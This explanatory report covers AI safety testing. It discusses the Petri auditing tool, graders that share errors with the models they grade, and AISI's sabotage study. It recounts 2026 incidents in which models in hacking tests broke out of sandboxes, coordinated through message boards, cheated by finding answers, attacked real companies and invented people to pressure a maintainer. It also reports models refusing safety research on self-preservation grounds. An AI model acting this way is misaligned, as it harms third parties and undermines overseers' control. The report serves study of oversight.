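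An audit can miss a fault because the grader doesn't flag a bad answer, or because the auditor never makes the softer request that would produce one. The grader also scores the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was, so a grader with the auditor's habits may rate a scenario as realistic when a person would find it odd. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool that generates both the seeds and the scoring dimensions from a short description of a behaviour, such as self-preservation. With this tool, a model's assumptions can also affect what counts as a fault.

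### Who maintains Petri, and which models it uses

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, saying this would help keep the tool "independent of any AI lab". Meridian Labs works on it with AISI's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in models and their safeguards. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists improving Petri among the projects the team might give trainee researchers.

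Petri, now owned by Meridian Labs, has no default models, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* tells users to name one for each role. Its example commands use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 as grader, with an OpenAI model under test. The original tutorial, *First audit*, used Claude models for all three roles. The example in Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on that runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, does the same, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both the grader and the model under test. Testers can choose other models, but those who copy these examples will use Anthropic's to audit and grade.

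For Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and ranked its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5, though it called the results very provisional. Anthropic has since used a wider mix of models as auditors and judges. *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each of 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 score every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best. The wider panel makes it less likely that Claude's good scores reflected only Claude's opinion, although the panel included Claude Opus 4.5 itself and GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5.2.

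### AISI's sabotage study

AISI used Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the tool's public release, then built a larger study on it. Anthropic runs Petri on the same models, so a weakness in the tool could affect both Anthropic's tests and AISI's.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if a developer used them as research assistants. A model might, for example, write useless training data or recommend a monitor that misses bad behaviour. The study covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

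In every scenario, the tested model had to improve, change or monitor an AI model. AISI varied the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at maths. It also varied the type of work, whether the model to be changed was the tested model itself, and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor throughout because it had preferred that model's work in early trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore tested itself, two closely related models and one competing model.

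AISI modified Petri because the standard version often produced unrealistic scenarios, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Its researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and used them to build an imitation of Claude Code, with a fixed set of tools, for the tested model to work in.

| Part of the study | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Petri, the underlying tool | Anthropic |
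| Auditor | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, chosen by AISI |
| Imitation of Claude Code | AISI, copying Anthropic's product |
| Scenarios | AISI |
| Real coding sessions, for comparison | AISI staff using Claude Code |
| Access to the models' reasoning | Anthropic for the Claude models; none for GPT-5 |
| Grader | An AI model that the study does not name |
| Final decision on flagged transcripts | Human reviewers |

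AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. The grader flagged a small share of transcripts, but people reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. In most, the tested model had done something less than ideal for a reason the reviewers found sensible. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later reported no spontaneous sabotage by newer Claude models either, and again found that some flags were the grader's errors.

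In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, on grounds such as that a model's self-preservation was sometimes worth protecting. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help an AISI researcher format the scenario descriptions for the study. In another project, it agreed to edit some transcripts only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. Refusals outside the tests were rare, but they show that a developer's model can refuse work that a tester relies on it to do.

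When a grader refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript without a score, according to release notes from Meridian Labs. If graders refuse mainly when a transcript is disturbing, the average of the remaining scores will make the tested model look better than it is.

### Could the models tell it was a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Across AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning.

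AISI also reran ordinary tasks from its staff's coding sessions in its imitation of Claude Code and asked models directly which version was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, often because the situations were more sensitive than everyday coding. AISI concluded in *Investigating models for misalignment* that the new set-up had mostly fixed the unrealistic surroundings, but that the tasks themselves could still reveal a test.

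The auditor could have made this problem look smaller than it was. It sometimes rewound a conversation when the tested model seemed suspicious, and some of AISI's figures count only the final branch. Souly and colleagues point out that the auditor might have failed to detect suspicion in that branch rather than avoided it. They expected the effect to be minor with current models. It would grow if auditors tried harder to avoid suspicion, and a blind spot shared by the auditor and the tested model would then be mistaken for a lack of suspicion.

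### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors are unrelated. To find out whether they share errors, researchers have to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

In this example, two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and every question has one right option and three wrong ones. The middle column shows the expected results if their errors were independent and they picked among the wrong options at random. The right-hand column is an invented example of two models with similar errors.

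| Result | Independent models | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 40 |
| Only one right | 320 | 200 |

The independent models agree on 653 answers and the similar ones on 760. The similarity score is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.760 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.31

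A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version that also accounts for the probability each model gave to every option. This version counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match, whereas an older measure counted any two wrong answers. The change makes it better for studying graders, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the tested model will accept the wrong answer, while one that arrives at a different wrong answer will still reject it.

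Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

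Some of this agreement may be unrelated to how companies build their models. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and both people and models choose them more often. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer the question correctly will appear to share an error. This would matter most for the best models, which make few real errors. But neither explanation easily accounts for the extra agreement between models from the same company.

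### Graders that favour their relatives

Goel and colleagues cite studies by Panickssery and others and by Liu and others that found that models rate their own outputs more highly. Some public rankings therefore leave out the model that does the grading. To test whether this is enough to prevent bias, Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. They compared the grades with the 39 models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

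All nine graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that was because better models deserve better marks, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

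Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low because the grader marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Outside testers often examine a model more capable than any released before it, so a grader of this kind could underestimate it.

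### Would a grader from another company help?

Using a grader from another company should help somewhat, since graders scored related models most generously, but how much it helps depends on the models. In the set of 71 models, many of them commercial, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Agreement rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. In the larger set, which consisted of open models, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while higher accuracy added only about 5.

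A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A tester who chose one to grade the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

Meridian Labs advises Petri's users to choose the strongest grader available because weak ones give noisy scores. This is sensible for each tester, but it leads all of them to the same few models, whose errors tend to be the most alike. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

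A panel of graders from several companies is better than one grader, but it can't remove errors that all the graders share. Voting among AI-written programs had the same limit in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. A panel may be most useful for finding transcripts that people should read, such as one that Claude scores 2 for deception and Gemini scores 8, because at least one of the scores is wrong.

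Both studies of shared errors used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly tested knowledge. Judging conduct could be easier, because a model may recognise sabotage in a transcript even if it would have done the same. It could also be harder, because a company trains its models to share certain values, so a Claude grader might readily accept another Claude model's excuse. Researchers could test this with the refusals in AISI's study, where Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help make models less self-preserving, while GPT-5 did not. They could have all three models grade the same refusals and check whether the Claude models graded more leniently.

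### Checking graders by hand

AISI's human reviewers found that the flagged transcripts they read were false alarms. This is some evidence of how often the grader flags transcripts wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often the grader misses sabotage, which matters more for safety. To measure that, people would have to read transcripts that the grader had passed.

If sabotage is rare, a person has to read many transcripts to find cases the grader missed. If the grader had missed one case in every 1,000 transcripts it passed, a person who read 300 of them at random would have about a 26% chance of finding one. They would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

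Testers could instead write transcripts that contain sabotage and see whether the grader catches them, which would take less work. If it caught 29 out of 29, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten cases of that kind. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their grader because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on, and invented cases would have helped with this too.

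Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and tested model against known answers, since a grader that is accurate about one model may score another too highly. Meridian Labs concedes that graders are "not perfectly calibrated" and suggests paying more attention to differences between runs than to the scores themselves. That works when the grader makes the same error in both runs, as it might with two versions of one model. It is less reliable for comparing two companies' models, because the grader's error may differ between them.

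Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in the test that no grader would report. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter to make the scenarios more realistic. Claude models then showed awareness of the test less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several models also scored lower for drastic action that nobody had asked for, which looked like better behaviour. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's staff thought it more likely that the new scenarios hid the opportunities for bad behaviour so well that some models hadn't noticed them.

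## Shared testing contractors and the incidents of summer 2026

Developers can also share an outside tester. Irregular, a security company that measures models' hacking ability, has worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the summer of 2026, all three disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's environment. OpenAI and AISI reported separate incidents in their own environments around the same time.

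### Two weeks of disclosures

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searched its own test records and found three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notified Irregular |
| July 28 | AISI discovered unsanctioned actions in one of its tests |
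| July 29 | Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| July 30 | Anthropic published its findings |
| August 4 | AISI published its incident report, and OpenAI described what its models had done at AISI and Irregular |
| August 5 | Meta disclosed an incident at Irregular |

All of these were hacking tests. The model usually had to find a hidden flag on a simulated network, much as in Cybench. It ran without the filters that normally block hacking because the testers wanted to measure its full ability.

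The Hugging Face breach did not involve an outside tester. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to work offline in the company's own research systems, but they got around the controls, left messages for one another and reached the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers.

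Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, which accounted for four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. All three models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was online.

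OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website from Irregular's environment after being given similar false instructions. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

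AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the sandbox.

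Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These ten runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left behind.

### One contractor, three developers

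An open internet connection at one contractor, Irregular, was a common cause of incidents involving models from three developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and a few models attacked the real site.

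The fictional company's name can explain only some of the incidents. The three that Anthropic first reported involved three different scenarios, and a model with internet access can publish a malicious package whatever the company is called. The wider fault was the internet connection, and Irregular acknowledges that most of the problems it found came from its controls on internet access. Anthropic attributed the connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither knew about it until Anthropic's review.

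Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January 2026, so the fault had existed for about half a year before anyone noticed it. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone reading the logs of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would therefore have had less than a 10% chance of finding one.

Trying to open a web page from inside the environment before the tests would probably have revealed the connection straight away. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described keeping models offline as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers could have checked too. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual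 behaviour and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

Sharing a contractor can lower the chance that any test environment is left open to the internet, while raising the chance that all of them are. Suppose any contractor has a 5% chance of leaving its test environment open. If three developers use three contractors whose mistakes are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one environment is open and about one chance in 8,000 that all three are. If the developers share a contractor, both probabilities are 5%. One contractor may therefore be safer for the real companies that a model could attack. But it is worse for measuring the models, because an open connection can spoil a result, as in the Kimi K3 test, and all three developers could be left without a clean result for comparison.

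### Was missing monitoring the common failure?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, other developers' tests were online by accident, and AISI's were online by choice. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The published accounts mostly support him, but they describe different failures.

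| Tests | Monitoring at the time | From the earliest known incident to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's | General security monitoring, not designed for the test | About three days |
| OpenAI's own | General security alerts, and staff who saw early signs | Nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Mostly automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards | About six months |

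AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. But AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions for breaches of the test's rules, which was the kind of monitoring Martin meant. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

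Martin's remark fits Anthropic well. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that a large security drive in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026), was also concerned about the apparent lack of live monitoring.

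OpenAI's own incident fits less well, because people there had seen part of the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' messages were. They fixed the faults they knew about, and hacking tests resumed. Better monitoring software might have produced a clearer warning, but someone would still have had to pass it on.

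Irregular describes a different difficulty, which is that ordinary security software flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, because hacking is the task. A useful monitor has to know which targets belong to the exercise. Meta's case is the hardest to judge, since Meta blamed the misconfiguration in its statement, and an open connection doesn't show how closely anyone was watching.

The type of monitor also matters. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new ones that can block an action in real time reliably detected the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A tester with only that type of monitor could therefore have missed the worst run, even if it monitored all of them.

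Models also faced tasks they could not finish as intended, a problem that recurred almost as often as poor monitoring. The test involved in the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported began when Claude could not reach its simulated target. At AISI, faulty prompts sometimes led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits.

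These obstacles probably encouraged the models to look elsewhere, but some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Live monitoring could have limited the damage either way, so Martin picked the more useful common failure, though "weren't being monitored" oversimplifies it.

### Why so few tests had live monitoring

The organisations commonly lacked purpose-built live monitoring, but this was a separate weakness at each one rather than a single shared cause. Irregular could protect all its customers by closing one connection, while each organisation had to improve its own monitoring.

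People who moved between labs and testers may have spread the practice of testing without live monitoring, or organisations may have copied one another's methods. AISI reported that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in tests of frontier models, which gives some support to the second explanation. If testers mainly compare themselves with other testers, an omission can look normal because everyone makes it. But nobody appears to have traced this one to a person, guide or software the organisations shared.

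Each organisation may also have made the same mistake separately because the danger was new. Earlier models could do little harm with an open connection, so live monitoring would rarely have caught anything important. AISI writes that it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Anthropic observed that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that the field probably needed new best practices, even for people who had followed all the existing ones.

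Two outside experts, Martin and Mittelsteadt, thought the missing precautions were elementary. This counts against the explanation, because it suggests that people with a different background might have insisted on them. But both spoke after the incidents, when the danger was easy to see. AISI also had relevant knowledge in-house, since it already used detailed network controls in all its other tests.

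Deadlines may also have mattered. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run at least thousands of simulations. Even testers who had never met or shared a method might put off building a complicated monitor if developers gave them so little time.

A later case suggests that inexperience was not the only problem. In October 2026, after all these disclosures, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs' report acknowledged a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. One small firm is weak evidence of how well the rest of the field had learned from the earlier incidents.

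The public record does not show whether shared staff and methods explain the lack of live monitoring. Internal records from before July 2026 could help if they showed why each organisation had decided against it, or that nobody had raised the question. Evidence of what testers with few ties to the leading labs were doing at the time would also help. If those testers routinely watched hacking agents live, a shared outlook among the others would be a more likely explanation. If they didn't, the lack of monitoring would more likely be due to the newness of the problem.

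### How one disclosure led to others

Close ties also helped bring the incidents to light. OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day and contacted Irregular, the contractor it shared with OpenAI, the following Monday. That Wednesday, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI about a second incident involving OpenAI's models.

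Anthropic was responding to a public announcement, so this didn't require personal friendships. The shared contractor did make a difference, because Irregular could look for the same fault in several customers' tests, which no single developer could do. AISI's discovery was more independent, since it came from AISI's own security alert, but AISI later looked through its past tests too. It had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

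Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Its staff came across them in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The transcripts contained the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is a small test of the search. A search that missed 40% of such incidents would still have a 13% chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing the transcripts of other Claude models, which risks shared errors.

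Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. An outside tester who had accepted the July account would also have relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

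Several of these organisations have turned to METR for reviews. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to review the Irregular incidents, and AISI is sharing transcripts from its own case with METR. This should help METR notice patterns that one organisation would miss, but METR's own blind spots could affect all three reviews.

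The terms of these reviews differ. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and the security alert on July 19, both of which would be central to judging OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's initial agreement with METR runs for eight weeks.

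### What the organisations changed

Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them. It is also expanding manual review, rechecking fictional names before each run, and setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer, which might have prevented the misunderstanding with Anthropic.

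UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Most testing could resume around the start of October. The National Cyber Security Centre, whose main field is not AI testing, supported the work.

OpenAI delayed training of its most advanced models and locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. It also promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including who approves internet access and when a test must stop. Meta said it was investigating.

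Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them under new conditions. It built a live monitor for its own tests that can block an attempt to escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Testers should:

- keep the environment offline by default, and check this before every test;
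- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision;
- confirm that the task is solvable in principle;
- tell the model what it may not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

These conditions address most of the known faults in the summer's tests, and it makes sense for Anthropic to share them rather than wait for each tester to discover the faults separately. But a developer is now telling outside testers how to run part of their work. If Anthropic has overlooked a danger, testers who only follow its list will overlook it too. They can avoid this by treating the list as a minimum and adding their own checks, especially ones suggested by people who had no part in writing it.

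### AISI's follow-up study

AISI spent the autumn investigating why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing a model did could affect the real internet. During a long task, a model writes a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

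After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this part of the study also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

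The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They also built 100 new simulated scenarios, ran eight models on them, and found that other models sometimes launched the same kind of attack as Mythos 5.

Of all the models, Mythos 5 most often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude have such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that made the attack look harmless.

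Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, October 23. AISI called it independent, but the two teams had worked closely together and discussed their findings. AISI's simulator was a version of Petri, a tool Anthropic created, and Anthropic had already proposed AISI's main explanation, "motivated reasoning". The cooperation gave AISI unusually good material, and AISI still published severe findings about Anthropic's model. But agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

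## Shared threat models and the choice of what to test

Testers decide which dangers to test for based on their threat model, or idea of how harm could come about. Testers who share a threat model can all fail to test for the same danger, even if they hire different people, write their own software and grade every answer by hand.

In the earlier example of a model with 100 faults, every tester had some chance of finding each fault. But if a fault lies outside everyone's threat model, nobody runs a test that could reveal it. If five of the 100 faults are like this, at least 5% will remain undetected no matter how many testers examine the model.

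### From an imagined attacker to a verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a threat model to reach its verdict on known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic assumes that the attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources, and it expects AI to help them mainly by supplying knowledge and skill. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle there is getting the materials. Its priority is biological weapons that could start a pandemic.

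To measure how much a model could help such people, Anthropic gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and another group had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% and the Claude group scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times. All the participants made critical errors.

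That result was too close to the threshold to be conclusive. Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of 13 points either way, so the improvement could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times, even if the control group's score was exact. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and has since applied them to all models at least as capable as Opus 4. It did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. With the safeguards in place, it judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from these weapons was "very low but not negligible".

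| Question | Anthropic's answer | What could show that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | People with limited resources | Evidence about real attackers |
| What holds them back? | Largely a lack of knowledge and skill | Laboratory trials and the history of past attempts |
| Which test represents that obstacle? | Writing a plan in two days | A comparison of people's plans with their success in a laboratory |
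| How much did the model help? | 2.53 times | A repeat of the trial |
| How much help is too much? | 2.8 times | No test, because this depends on how much risk is acceptable |
| How would attackers get past the safeguards? | With a trick that keeps working for weeks or months | Evidence about real attackers |

An outside tester who repeated the trial would get a second estimate of how much the model helped, but would reuse the other five answers. No score on the plans can show that Anthropic imagined the wrong attacker. The company is open about much of this. It says that it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that turns theory into results, matters. It also has to use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

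In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The planning trial was meant to represent novices rather than scientists. Anthropic has a second threat model for better-resourced groups, including teams backed by experts, but it covers novel weapons. A trained scientist working alone on a known pathogen would fall somewhere between the two threat models.

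The same assumptions determine how people test the safeguards. Anthropic expects an attack to take months and require dozens of questions, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer many forbidden questions without making its answers worse. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new one, but they may only try to get answers to eight questions that Anthropic supplies. This makes success easy to judge, but it also prevents the hackers from discovering other dangerous questions that the safeguards fail to recognise.

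Testers searching for a way past a filter would also miss places where it was switched off, because they would have no reason to check whether it was running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards offer less assurance if attackers need only brief help, such as a detailed plan they can get in one session and carry out alone. In its own trial, participants had only two days and still wrote much better plans with Claude, though their critical errors suggest they would have needed more help.

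A developer can also change a verdict by redefining the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the old threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one is whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models do not meet the new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. The new threshold may describe the danger better, but a tester who adopted Anthropic's threshold could have reached a more reassuring verdict in June than in April without running any new tests.

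### How the list of dangers spread

Most frontier developers now have a safety policy that names the dangers they test for, and METR helped shape the first of these policies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and thanked METR for its help with the tests for autonomy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three policies and found that all covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous action by AI.

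In 2024 METR also wrote an example protocol for turning the results of an autonomy test into a decision. Under it, a company must choose what probability of catastrophe it will accept, estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause one, and allow for later improvements to the model. METR did not feel able to recommend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very cautious figure, saying that a model that could handle only tasks of less than an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. By 2026 METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, on a slightly different measure, so companies could no longer use the one-hour figure to clear the newest models.

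At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and take precautions. Geoffrey Irving, who had recently moved from DeepMind to AISI, a government tester, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he worked on the wording within days of starting, to make sure the technical details were right. He therefore helped word a promise that his former employer signed. However, correcting technical details is different from choosing which risks to test for, and Irving doesn't say what he changed.

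The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, spread more detailed assumptions about threats and how to test for them. It organised an expert workshop that informed Anthropic's threat models for biological weapons, and published a classification of methods for testing biological risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, refers readers to that classification.

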